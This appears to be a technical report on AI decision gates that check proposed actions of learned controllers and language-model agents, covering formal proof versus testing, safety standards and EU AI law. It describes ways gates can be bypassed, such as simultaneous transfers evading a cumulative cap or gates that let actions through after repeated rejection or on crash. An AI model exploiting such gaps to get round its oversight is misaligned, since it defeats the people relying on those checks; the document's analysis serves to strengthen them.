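# Formal verification and empirical testing of AI decision gates in industry: what is required and what each can show

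## What is an AI decision gate, and what has to be shown about it?

An AI decision gate is a component that checks each action a learned system proposes and allows, blocks or replaces it before it takes effect. A learned system, typically a neural network, gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Gates sit between neural networks and the valves of a plant, between experimental flight controllers and an aircraft's control surfaces, and between language models and software that moves money. Aerospace engineers mostly call this run-time assurance, roboticists call it a safety filter, reinforcement learning researchers call it a shield, and people who build language-model agents tend to call it a guardrail.

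A separate gate lets engineers use a new kind of controller before there are methods to verify it. Those methods have historically arrived years or decades after the controller, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial on these designs. With a gate, one team can work on the controller's performance while the safety argument depends on the gate, which is usually much simpler.

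Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, defines a gate mathematically as a computable function. Its inputs are the history of actions that have already taken effect, the action now proposed, and the scores of any classifiers that judge that action. It returns *allow*, *block*, or *substitute* with a replacement action. Ray calls a gate sound if no stream of proposals, however bad, can lead to actions that break the policy. A gate is transparent if it leaves every action unchanged in a stream that already complies with the policy. Whoever installs a gate wants both properties, but a gate can be sound without being transparent. In Ray's setting, a gate that blocks everything is sound but useless. A block on an acceptable action is a false block, similar to the needless shutdown that process engineers call a spurious trip.

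Ray writes about software, where blocking is always a safe default because a blocked action leaves no trace in the outside world. Blocking is not always safe with machinery, since pressure in a vessel, for example, can keep rising while a gate blocks commands. A gate on machinery may therefore need to act as well as refuse.

### Where the learned part sits

The simplest arrangement puts a conventional gate, with no learned parts, around a learned controller. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, describes this as using non-AI safety functions to protect AI-controlled equipment. The gate monitors the state of the equipment and the controller's commands, and intervenes near a safety boundary. Some gates switch to a pre-planned safe manoeuvre. Others filter the command. In the design that *Systems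 Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines, a small calculation finds the command within the limits that is closest to the neural network's own. Besides correct mathematics, such a filter needs fresh estimates of the state with justified error bounds, feasible corrective actions, and a fallback for when the calculation fails, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned systems that act in the physical world.

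When part of the gate is itself learned, the check is no longer exact. An example is a network that decides from camera images whether a person is standing in a robot's path. Nobody can write rules for what a person looks like in pixels, so the check has to come from data. ISO/IEC assign such a system to usage level A1, which covers AI that sits inside the safety system and can make its decisions automatically. Ray separates predicates (basic true-or-false statements) that a program can settle, such as whether the day's transfers to one recipient exceed a cap, from those that need a fallible judge, such as whether an email contains personal data. A fallible judge has a false-alarm rate and a miss rate, and moving its threshold to lower one generally raises the other.

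The remaining arrangement is a gate on the tool calls of a language-model agent. A tool call is a structured request, written by the model, for a program to do something such as cancel a booking or sell shares. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) show in *Reason Less, Verify More* why these calls need checking. In the airline benchmark they studied, the cancellation tool can carry out a well-formed request that the airline's policy forbids, without reporting an error. Their gates are short functions that read the tool's name, its arguments and the current database, and return allow or reject. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a gate of this kind, which runs outside the agent's code and intercepts each request. AWS announced its general release in March 2026, in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*. This gate can also check earlier events in a session. One sample rule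 in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits a share sale only if a matching approval came within the previous hour. The gate refuses any request that no rule permits.

Tool-call gates can have learned parts too, so these arrangements overlap. *Think Before You Act* (2026), which uses the phrase "decision gate" in its title, describes a gate in which ordinary code checks whatever the tool records can settle, while a separate learned model answers questions about the conversation, such as whether the user asked for this action. The gate treats an answer as "no" only when the model gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less. After the gate has sent a proposed change back twice, it lets the next proposal through unchecked. Reddy and colleagues' gates have a smaller gap, because a call goes ahead if the gate itself crashes. Both choices are defensible for a customer-service agent, where endless refusal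 also causes problems. But neither system checks every action, and a plant engineer would normally choose the opposite default. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a university text on protective systems, gives as a sample requirement that loss of power to the controller de-energises the shutdown valves, which takes the plant to safety.

### The running example: a pressure vessel

Consider a vessel with a pressure rating of 100 bar. The example is invented and its numbers are illustrative. A learned optimiser, which its makers trained to get as much product through the plant as possible, proposes valve moves every 0.5 s. Pressure can rise by at most 4 bar/s, and the relief valve, which vents the vessel, needs 2 s to open. A conventional gate stands between the optimiser and the valves. The plant's engineers have set four requirements:

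- R1: above 80 bar, no command that reduces outflow passes.
- R2: after a reading of 90 bar or more, the relief valve is open within 2 s.
- R3: after a trip (an automatic safety shutdown), no optimiser command passes until an operator resets.
- R4: after a trip, production eventually resumes.

R1 and R3 only require the gate to refuse commands. R2 requires it to act, because refusing commands does not bring the pressure down. R4 is included because the other three would be satisfied if the vessel never ran again.

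### Hazards, safety functions and SIL

Functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with this sort of active protection, has a fixed vocabulary, most of which comes from IEC 61508, a standard for electrical and programmable safety systems in any industry. A hazard is a potential source of harm, which means injury to people or damage to property or the environment. In the example, the hazard is the fluid under pressure, and the hazardous event is the pressure going above 100 bar. A safe state is a condition of the equipment in which that event cannot develop. In this case, the relief valve is open and the optimiser is cut off. A safety function brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazardous event threatens. Opening the relief valve on a high reading is a safety function.

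IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, which limit how often a safety function may fail. A SIL applies to a single safety function, not to the whole protective system. If a function faces less than one demand a year on average, the measure is the probability that it fails on demand. If demands come more often, or the function runs as part of normal operation, the measure is the rate of dangerous failures per hour. Each band below includes its lower limit and excludes its upper one.

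| SIL | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Lundteigen gives the example of a function with a failure probability of 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 band. It may fail once in 200 demands, so with one demand a year, it would fail to prevent the hazardous event about once in 200 years. In the right-hand column, the upper limit of SIL 3 corresponds to one dangerous failure in roughly 1,140 years of operation.

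The vessel could well need both columns. If pressure reaches 90 bar less than once a year, R2 is a low-demand function. But the optimiser makes about 63 million proposals a year, and a command to reduce outflow when pressure is above 80 bar might easily come up every week. If the plant relies on R1 for safety, the hourly figure applies to R1.

These figures suit random hardware faults, such as a valve that sticks, better than systematic failures, such as a mistake in the gate's program. A systematic failure has a definite cause, recurs whenever the same circumstances do, and can be removed only by changing the design or the way of working. Lundteigen points out that the calculated probabilities do not cover every type of failure. A SIL therefore also sets how strictly engineers must develop the function, with techniques that vary by level.

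### Proof and test

A specification states what the gate must do. IEC 61511, the process industry's counterpart to IEC 61508, requires the specification of a safety function to include the safe state, the trip point, the response time, the rules for resetting and the highest tolerable rate of spurious trips. R2 gives a trip point and a response time, and R3 gives a reset rule, but none of the four requirements limits spurious trips. A gate that shut the plant down every day without cause, and let production resume once the operator had reset it, would satisfy all four.

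That gap shows why engineers distinguish verification from validation. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines verification as establishing that a system meets its specification, and validation as establishing that it is fit for its purpose. Verifying the vessel's gate means showing that it meets R1 to R4, while validating it means showing that R1 to R4 are the right requirements, that 80 bar is a sensible limit, and that a plant which obeys them is both safe and worth running. A gate can pass verification but fail validation. Reddy and colleagues audited their airline gates, all of which apply their written rules deterministically, and found that one had 100% precision over 161 rejections while another had 5%. On the usual meaning of precision, about 19 in 20 of the second gate's blocks were false.

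Testing means running the gate, or the whole plant, on chosen cases and comparing what happens with what should happen. It can serve verification or validation. Formal verification proves, usually by machine, that the gate's actual program or a model of the gate meets a formal specification, which is written in a language with exact mathematical meaning. For requirements about order and timing, that language is usually a temporal logic. The proof covers every case its model allows, including cases no one has tested.

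The vessel is simple enough to show the difference by hand. Suppose the gate reads the pressure every 0.5 s, each reading is exact, and the gate signals the relief valve to open at the first reading of 90 bar or more. The previous reading was below 90 bar, and the pressure rises by at most 4 bar/s, so it is below 92 bar when the signal is sent. The valve takes 2 s to open, which adds at most 8 bar. The pressure is therefore still below 100 bar when the valve is fully open, whatever the optimiser did in the meantime, and it stays below 100 bar if the open valve stops the rise. This argument covers infinitely many pressure curves and requires no knowledge of how the neural network works, whereas ten thousand simulated runs would cover at most ten thousand curves.

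But the argument assumes the valve takes 2 s. If the real valve has corroded and needs 3 s, the vessel can exceed its rating even though the proof is still correct for its model. One test on the real valve would reveal the slower response. R2 also leaves no time for the gate's own electronics, because the valve uses the full 2 s, so even a tenth of a second of signal delay would violate R2.

Tool-call gates have a similar problem. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports a case from AWS's account of Dogwood, its language for rules that depend on earlier calls. A rule caps total transfers at $5,000 by adding up the completed ones. If an agent sends three $2,000 transfers at once, none has completed when the gate checks the others, so all three pass. Tests that send transfers one at a time would miss this, and a proof would catch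 it only if its model allowed simultaneous calls.

Learned components make a gate harder to verify formally, because a proof needs a formal specification and it may be impossible to write one for them. The National Academies give the example of specifying that an image contains a car, and conclude that verification of such components has to rely on testing instead.

R4 is difficult for another reason, even if the gate has no learned part. It sets no deadline, so no finite test record can show that the gate has violated it. However long the plant has stood idle, production could still resume. The gate also can't satisfy R4 on its own, because R3 leaves the reset to an operator. Any proof of R4 therefore has to assume that an operator eventually performs the reset.

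## Do functional-safety standards require formal proof?

None of the main standards for conventional safety software requires formal proof. They recommend formal methods at their higher levels, and the aircraft standard lets developers use proof in place of some tests. In these standards, "formal methods" means mathematical techniques for specifying, designing and checking software, so the term covers formal specification as well as formal verification.

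The standards matter for decision gates because a gate with no learned parts is ordinary safety software, whatever controller it supervises. They also give engineers a reason to keep the gate separate from the controller. Under IEC 61508-3, a program that implements any safety function counts as safety-related in its entirety, according to the supplementary document IEC TS 61508-3-2, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2024). If the vessel's optimiser and its gate were one program, the neural network would fall under the same software requirements as the gate. Large programs also have more defects for their size than small ones, according to Malm, Vuori and colleagues in *Safety-critical software in machinery applications* (2011), which is another reason to keep the two separate.

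### The technique tables in IEC 61508-3

Part 3 of IEC 61508 covers software. Mistakes in a program are systematic failures, so Part 3 mainly regulates how developers write and check software. Its tables list techniques for each stage of development, graded by the systematic capability the software needs (IEC, 2010). Systematic capability is rated from SC 1 to SC 4 and expresses confidence that protection against systematic failures is good enough for the corresponding SIL. According to Malm and colleagues, the standard includes more than 80 programming and testing methods.

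According to Lundteigen, a developer who leaves out a "highly recommended" technique has to explain why. A developer can replace a "recommended" technique with another of similar capability without justifying the choice. A dash means no recommendation either way. A developer who uses a "not recommended" technique should justify using it. The hardware tables in Part 2 also have a "mandatory" grade, but the software tables do not.

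In the 2010 edition, the entries that matter most for proof are as follows (HR = highly recommended, R = recommended).

| Stage and technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety requirements: formal methods | – | R | R | HR |
| Safety requirements: semi-formal methods | R | R | HR | HR |
| Software design: formal design and refinement | – | R | R | HR |
| Module testing: formal verification | – | – | R | R |
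| Verification: formal proof | – | R | R | HR |
| Verification: static analysis | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Verification: dynamic analysis and testing | R | HR | HR | HR |

Semi-formal methods use notations such as data-flow and sequence diagrams, which have fixed symbols but can leave some of their meaning undefined. Static analysis examines a program's code without running it.

A developer who omits a highly recommended technique has to record the reasons during safety planning and get the assessor to agree. The reasons must address the properties the technique should have secured, such as complete requirements or freedom from design faults. For writing requirements, however, the standard treats formal and semi-formal methods as alternatives, so a SIL 4 developer can use diagrams and has to justify only the choice between the two. Formal proof has no such alternative at the verification stage,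 so a SIL 4 developer who relies on testing and static analysis has to explain why. Developers below SIL 4 don't have to. If R2 on the vessel is a SIL 2 function, its engineers can skip formal proof without giving a reason, as long as their other techniques do a similar job.

Hardware designers have even more freedom. In the Part 2 table that Lundteigen reproduces, they must choose at least one of six measures, which include formal methods, checklists, simulations and inspections. Formal methods are at most "recommended" in that table, even at SIL 4.

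How good an explanation has to be depends partly on the assessor. According to Lundteigen, an independent functional safety assessment is typically done by one or two people, who spend a few days preparing and another day or two on site, and who spot-check the main documents. Her sample checklist covers whether the engineers have calculated the response time and whether outputs stay in the safe state until a reset, which are close to R2 and R3. A proof could support a "yes" to either, but so could an ordinary calculation or a test.

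Restrictions on programming languages constrain engineers more in practice. Lundteigen describes the safety manual for ABB's 800xA controllers, which many process plants could use to run a gate like the vessel's. For SIL applications, the manual prohibits loops in Structured Text, a text-based programming language. It allows sequential function charts, which describe step-by-step procedures, only up to SIL 2. If a program breaks certain rules, the engineering software will not load it onto the controller. These rules also make proof easier, because a program without loops has a limited number of paths to check.

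### The entry on artificial intelligence

The software tables have one entry on artificial intelligence, marked with a dash at SIL 1 and "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* treats this as the standard's key guidance on AI. Lundteigen makes the stronger claim that the 2010 edition does not permit AI.

The standard's wording is weaker than Lundteigen's reading of it. The entry concerns AI that corrects faults, and a developer can still use a "not recommended" technique with a justification. Lundteigen's reading is closer to what would happen in practice, though, because safety software should have properties such as a correct specification, simplicity and predictable behaviour. A neural network's specification is only implicit in its training data, and reviewers can't check its code in the usual way.

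This still allows a plant to run a learned optimiser behind a conventional gate, provided the safety case does not rely on the optimiser. But it is a serious obstacle for a gate that itself depends on a neural network, such as one that uses a camera to detect people.

### Ladkin's criticism

Peter Ladkin, a system-safety specialist, argues in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (2011) that the standard's recommendation of "formal methods" is too vague to be useful. He compares it with the entry for reliability block diagrams, a specific technique that calculates a system's reliability from that of its parts. "Formal methods" covers hundreds of techniques, for tasks from writing requirements to checking machine code, and the standard gives developers little idea which to use or for what.

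He gives the example of a summer intern who uses PVS, a theorem prover, to show that a software design meets its requirements. The company can then claim to have used formal methods, but the intern may have misstated the requirements or misused PVS, or the team may have changed the design afterwards. A faulty code generator or compiler could also introduce an error even if the design was correct. *The Use of Formal Methods*, a later version of the essay, adds an experienced engineer who does the same proof well. Even that proof doesn't show that the program implements the design. Similarly, a machine-checked version of the argument that the vessel's pressure stays below 100 bar would be a formal proof, but it would cover a model of the plant and none of the gate's code.

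Ladkin also objects more broadly to IEC 61508, which mostly regulates how developers work. He argues that nobody has reliably shown that a given process makes software good, and he would rather the standard required evidence about the software itself. He and other software engineers listed 26 tasks for which mature mathematical methods exist, including formal analysis of requirements, proof that source code fulfils a design, and automatic construction of runtime monitors. An assessor could ask about each task separately. Ladkin accepts that ticking off the list would not be enough, because someone also has to do the tasks well.

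*Proposal for Improving the Applicability of Formal Methods* (2015) found that the 2010 edition does not require developers to check whether safety requirements are consistent and complete. Requirements are consistent if they do not contradict each other. Completeness is harder to define, since no one can list every possible danger. Ladkin proposes relative completeness, which means that the requirements should exclude all the dangerous behaviour that can be described in their own vocabulary.

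The vessel's requirements fail this check. R2 sets a deadline for opening the relief valve but no minimum time for keeping it open, so a gate that repeatedly opened and closed the valve could comply while the pressure stayed dangerously high. An engineer could find that gap by working through the terms already in R1 to R4. The same exercise would not reveal that the vented product is toxic, because the requirements have no term for what leaves the vessel. Ladkin leaves such hazards to be discovered later.

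### What the 2024 specification adds

The 2015 paper also proposed a technical specification on how to use formal methods with IEC 61508. IEC published one, IEC TS 61508-3-2, in August 2024. It is built around what IEC calls assurance points, each consisting of two pieces of software or documentation and a property of the pair that can be proved mathematically. For the vessel's gate, the pair could be the design and the source code, and the property could be that the code does what the design specifies. A claim in this form is more specific than "we used formal methods" because it identifies what the developer has proved and about which documents.

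The specification starts with safety requirements. Developers have to write an unambiguous, rigorous formal specification of them for the software components, in a language of their choice. IEC lists three ways in which this can go wrong:

- The requirements may omit a dangerous behaviour.
- They may be ambiguous. R1 applies "above 80 bar", which could mean the true pressure or the latest reading. Between readings, these can drift almost 2 bar apart.
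- The language may be too coarse to separate dangerous behaviour from harmless behaviour. If it can only describe commands as opening or closing a valve, the gate may block a closure that another valve's opening more than offsets. This would be a false block.

The next step is a formal architecture or design specification. Under the IEC definition, one specification "fulfils" another only if the second follows from the first by formal proof. A design for the gate would therefore fulfil R1 if R1 could be proved from only the design and any stated assumptions. Testing the design on examples would not meet that definition.

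Developers then choose what IEC calls the executable source code level, the level at which source code completely describes the program's behaviour. For example, an engineer might draw the gate as a state machine, a diagram of its modes and the events that move it between them, and generate C code from the diagram. Either the diagram or the code could serve as the source level, but the translation between them must preserve the meaning in both cases. Coding standards help by banning language features with unclear behaviour. IEC gives pointers, variables that hold memory addresses, as an example of a feature they typically exclude.

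The next clause covers compilation, which turns source code into the object code that the processor runs. *The Use of Formal Methods* explains that this step needs separate attention because a compiler may produce object code that behaves subtly differently from what an engineer reading the source would expect. Ladkin proposed a rigorous demonstration that the object code fulfils the source code.

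Run-time errors, such as division by zero or a number too large for its storage space, have a separate clause. IEC states that the methods recommended in the 2010 edition do not rule out these errors, although developers now have techniques that exclude many types. Such an error can stop a gate's program even when its logic is correct. For example, R2 would fail if an overflow halted the vessel's gate at 91 bar.

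The last clause covers applicable techniques, and a table in a normative annex, which forms part of the requirements, lists them. Other annexes give guidance on tools and on the properties that each technique can assure. The techniques include:

- model checking, which goes through a collection of program states, usually in simplified form, and checks a property in each;
- theorem proving, in which a program looks for a formal proof (a failed search does not always mean that no proof exists);
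- abstract interpretation, which analyses simplified program states and never reports that a property holds when it does not.

IEC also defines worst-case execution time analysis, which finds a trustworthy upper limit on how long a task takes on particular hardware. R2 leaves no time for the gate to run, so the vessel's engineers would need a faster valve or a longer deadline. They would then need this analysis to show that the gate's program fits in the time gained. If other tasks can interrupt or delay the gate, the engineers would also need to analyze its worst-case response time.

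### What conformity to it means

To conform, a developer must show that the software meets all the relevant requirements and justify which ones are relevant. Only clauses about the stages where the developer uses mathematical techniques are relevant. Two products can therefore both conform with very different amounts of proof, and a buyer would need to ask which assurance points each developer completed.

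Formal verification gives greater confidence that the software meets the requirements of its SIL, which raises its systematic capability. IEC gives no figure for how much it reduces the likelihood of failure. IEC also acknowledges that a proof may be possible in principle but too long to write out in full or for an assessor to check reliably. It adds that some formal verification methods do not provide certainty.

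The document is a technical specification, which has a lower status than an international standard. IEC describes all its publications as recommendations for international use and does not certify conformity itself. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3 does not oblige a developer to follow the 2024 specification, though a customer could require it by contract.

The specification addresses Ladkin's main complaint well, because a developer who follows its clauses has to name the technique and the property. The clauses follow the same order as his five proposals: requirements, design, source code, object code and run-time errors. The specification is weaker on his concern about who does the work, since a correctly labelled proof can still contain an intern's misreading of the requirements. Its use is also voluntary, so a developer can keep making the vague claim Ladkin objected to.

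### The third edition of IEC 61508

The third edition of Part 3 of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) may change this a little. It clarifies the formal-methods requirements for every stage of software development and refers to the 2024 specification. The reference should make the specification harder for assessors to ignore, but it does not by itself make proof compulsory. IEC's 2025 committee draft kept the technique tables in a normative annex.

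IEC also lists changes to Part 1, which sets the general requirements. The changes include more detailed rules on people's competence, which are relevant to the intern problem. Part 1 now also addresses AI in its scope, largely by referring to outside guidance.

IEC registered the final draft of Part 3 on 1 June 2026, and voting closed on 13 November with the edition still in development. As of December 2026, developers therefore work to the 2010 edition. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*), and Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) also gives 2027 as the likely year for the main parts.

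### Aircraft software: proof in place of some tests

Aircraft developers can get more direct credit for a proof. Their main software standard is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. While IEC 61508-3 grades techniques, DO-178C sets objectives, such as showing that code complies with its detailed requirements. The objectives become more demanding as the consequences of a software failure get worse, from Level E, where it has no effect on safety, to Level A, where it could be catastrophic. Developers normally meet them with reviews, analyses and tests. A supplement, DO-333, explains how developers who choose to use formal methods can replace part of that work with formal analysis.

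To receive this credit for a proof, the developer must use a notation with a precise mathematical meaning and a sound method, which is one that never reports a property as true when it may be false. The developer must also state and justify every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can send. If the developer relies on a tool's output without checking it another way, the tool needs qualification, a separate process that shows it is dependable enough for that use.

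Proof can most readily replace tests of low-level requirements, which describe individual pieces of code. For the vessel, one such requirement would be that the gate signals the relief valve at 90 bar and above. A tester would try values such as 89.9, 90.0 and 90.1, but a proof would cover every value the program can represent.

Removing tests can also reduce structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests have exercised. DO-178C uses this measure to find missing tests and code that serves no requirement. At Level A, tests must show that each condition in a decision can independently change the outcome. A proof doesn't exercise the code, so DO-333 instead requires the developer to show that the analysis covers each requirement fully, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code has no unintended data flows or extraneous parts. If the proof is about source code,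 the developer must also show that the proven property still holds in the compiled code.

Under DO-333, developers can do less testing, but they still have to run tests on the target computer, the type of hardware that will fly. These tests check that the software works with the hardware and meets its high-level requirements there. They can reveal a wrongly scaled sensor input, a memory conflict or a badly timed interrupt, any of which a proof about the source code might miss.

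The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts DO-178C and its supplements as one way, but not the only way, to show compliance with its rules. Nearly all developers of certified aircraft software follow DO-178C, which does not require formal methods.

### Railways and road vehicles

Railway standards recommend formal methods more strongly than IEC 61508-3, which reserves "highly recommended" for SIL 4. EN 50128, the European railway software standard that EN 50716 replaced in 2023, recommended formal methods at SIL 1 and SIL 2 and highly recommended them at SIL 3 and SIL 4, both for writing software requirements and for design. Formal proof, as a verification technique, had the same grades. For requirements, developers could still choose one or more techniques from a list that also included modelling, structured methods and decision tables.

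EN 50716 has a table entry on AI and machine learning, with no recommendation for or against at Basic Integrity, the level below SIL 1. *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment from the European standards body CENELEC, adds guidance on the entry without changing the technical requirements. It explains that learned functions are difficult because developers cannot trace system requirements to parts of a trained model, and the training data probably won't represent every possible input. It also clarifies that the table covers the design of operational software. A railway supplier could therefore use an AI tool to help write a conventional gate without falling under this entry, though the standard's separate rules on support tools would apply.

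Under EU law, manufacturers who follow a standard are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements once the EU's Official Journal cites it. *Railway Applications* links EN 50716 to Directive 2016/797, on railway interoperability, but IEC 61508 has no such link to any EU directive, according to Gofore.

The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, is the least demanding on formal proof. Its automotive safety integrity levels run from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. Its software part marks methods "++" for highly recommended, "+" for recommended and "o" for no recommendation. In the 2018 edition, formal verification of software architecture and of individual units of code gets "o" at ASIL A and B and "+" at ASIL C and D. At every level, formal notations get "+" and requirements-based unit testing gets "++". Developers choose a suitable combination of methods and give a rationale for it,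 so they can reach ASIL D without a formal proof.

The positions as of December 2026 are:

| Standard | Position on formal methods | Level | Binding? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IEC 61508-3:2010 | Formal proof recommended, then highly recommended | Recommended at SIL 2 and 3; highly recommended at SIL 4 | No, but omitting it at SIL 4 needs a reason that the assessor accepts |
| IEC TS 61508-3-2:2024 | Formal safety requirements, with proof possible at each later step | Safety software developed to IEC 61508-3 | Only for developers who claim conformity, and only the relevant clauses |
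| IEC 61508-3, third edition | Clearer requirements and a reference to the 2024 specification | All stages of software development | Not yet in force |
| DO-178C with DO-333 | Sound formal analysis can replace some reviews and tests | Depends on the objectives for the software's level | Proof is optional; the conditions bind developers who use it for credit |
| EN 50716:2023 | Formal methods and proof among the graded techniques | In its predecessor, EN 50128: recommended at SIL 1 and 2; highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4 | No, since developers can choose other techniques |
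| ISO 26262-6:2018 | Formal verification recommended | ASIL C and D | No |

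## What do AI laws and AI-specific safety standards add?

AI laws and AI-specific safety standards mainly add duties to measure how well a learned system performs and to prepare for its failures. None of them makes formal proof compulsory. The EU's AI Act relies on tests against thresholds that the developer sets in advance. The EU's machinery law puts absolute limits on what a learning machine may do, but doesn't prescribe how to demonstrate compliance with them. ASTM F3269, an aviation standard on run-time assurance, calls most clearly for a conventional safeguard around the learned part. Little of this was binding in December 2026, because the EU had postponed its main rules for AI and most of the standards were voluntary guidance or drafts.

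### Which systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a product law meant to create a uniform legal framework for developing, selling and using AI systems in the EU (recital 1). Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6(1), a learned system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I and must be assessed by an outside body. A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

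Both routes depend on what counts as a safety component, and the EU changed that definition in July 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the term covers any component whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, decides the intended purpose. AI used solely for non-safety matters such as performance optimisation does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

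That exception makes the vessel's optimiser hard to classify. Its purpose is to raise output, so its maker could argue that it is not a safety component. But a bad command from the optimiser could burst the vessel if the gate did not block it. The Omnibus does not settle whether to judge the optimiser's failure with or without the gate in place. If it is judged with the gate, evidence that the gate works also helps to keep the optimiser out of the high-risk category.

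A gate made of hand-written rules is probably not an AI system under the Act, which is aimed at software that infers its outputs rather than software that only carries out rules written by people. The boundary is less clear for elaborate gates. The Omnibus adds a list of codes that describe which AI systems an assessor is competent to judge, and one code covers expert systems and AI based on "search and optimisation". A program that compares a pressure reading with 80 bar is far from that description, but a filter that searches for the nearest safe command is closer to it.

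Most language-model agents with gates on their tool calls fall outside the high-risk rules. Annex III does not list airline customer service, for example, but it does list assessing people's creditworthiness, so the Act's requirements would apply to an agent that does this, with or without a gate.

### Articles 9 and 15: tests and thresholds

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, remove or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system before selling it, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose.

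Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must state the accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Providers can achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. This is the closest the Act comes to a decision gate, but redundancy is optional.

Neither article mentions formal verification. A provider could include a proof in its evidence, but the Act has no equivalent of the aviation supplement DO-333, which specifies when a proof can replace a test.

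A probabilistic threshold can leave open when errors occur and how long they last. Suppose the vessel's engineers replace its pressure sensor with a neural network that estimates pressure from temperature and flow. The network now performs part of R2's function, so it is a safety component. Its maker might set a threshold of an error below 1 bar in 99.9% of test cases. At one estimate every 0.5 s, a network that only just met this threshold would make about 63,000 errors of 1 bar or more a year. These could be harmless if they were brief and all occurred at 40 bar, but a run of low estimates at 91 bar could make the relief valve open too late. The Act leaves the provider to choose a threshold that takes this into account, whereas a SIL under IEC 61508 has a fixed range of failure rates.

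The Omnibus also gives providers more opportunity to collect test evidence. The Act's rules for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions, outside special supervised schemes, used to cover only Annex III uses. The Omnibus has extended them to products in Section A of Annex I, which remain directly under the Act. Each member state can decide whether to allow such tests for products in Section B, such as aircraft and road vehicles, which other EU laws regulate.

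### Who checks the evidence

Article 43 of the AI Act covers conformity assessment, the process of showing that a system meets the requirements. For most Annex III uses, including critical infrastructure, the provider carries out the assessment itself. For a safety component in a Section A product, the provider follows the procedure in that product's law and adds the AI Act's technical requirements. The assessment also covers the provider's quality management.

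Pressure equipment is still in Section A, so the vessel's learned pressure estimator would follow this route. The law on pressure equipment usually requires a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a national authority, for a gas vessel rated at 100 bar. That body would have to assess the neural network as well as the vessel itself. To keep doing such work, notified bodies appointed under product laws have to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

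Some other product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by a notified body if it follows harmonised standards cited in the EU's Official Journal. The Omnibus preserves that choice for products with high-risk AI, but only if such standards, or substitute specifications from the European Commission, also cover all the AI Act's technical requirements. A learned safety component therefore doesn't automatically require an outside assessor, though in practice it might at first because the standards are late.

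The duties on Section A products may also shrink. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where a product law already gives equal or better protection, so that the overlapping parts of the AI Act can stop applying.

### What the Omnibus postponed

The European Union gives the late standards as one of its main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules, along with delays in setting up national authorities. The start date for Annex III uses has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026.

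Articles 9 and 15 were therefore not binding on anyone in December 2026. The Omnibus did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 43, but that article has no practical effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply.

Many systems will be exempt even after those dates. If a manufacturer lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date, it can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A company that sold its first learned pressure estimator in July 2028 could still be selling the same model years later without the evidence that Articles 9 and 15 require. It would have to consider whether retraining the network counts as a significant change.

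### Machinery: absolute limits and an outside assessor

The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I, so builders of robots and other machines will not have to meet Articles 9 and 15 directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, along with rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028.

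That machinery law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). On 20 January 2027 it replaces a directive from 2006. For about 18 months after that, its existing text will cover learned safety functions, but the AI requirements that the Commission has yet to add may not apply.

Part A of the existing text's first annex already lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. It also lists machines with such systems built in. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, confirms that third-party assessment is compulsory for everything in Part A. For machines with these systems built in, only the learned system needs that assessment.

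Part B lists conventional "logic units to ensure safety functions", which a manufacturer can assess itself if it fully applies harmonised standards. A machine builder could therefore certify a gate of hand-written rules in-house but would need an outside assessor for a learned gate that did the same job. This gives builders a practical reason to keep learned parts out of their gates.

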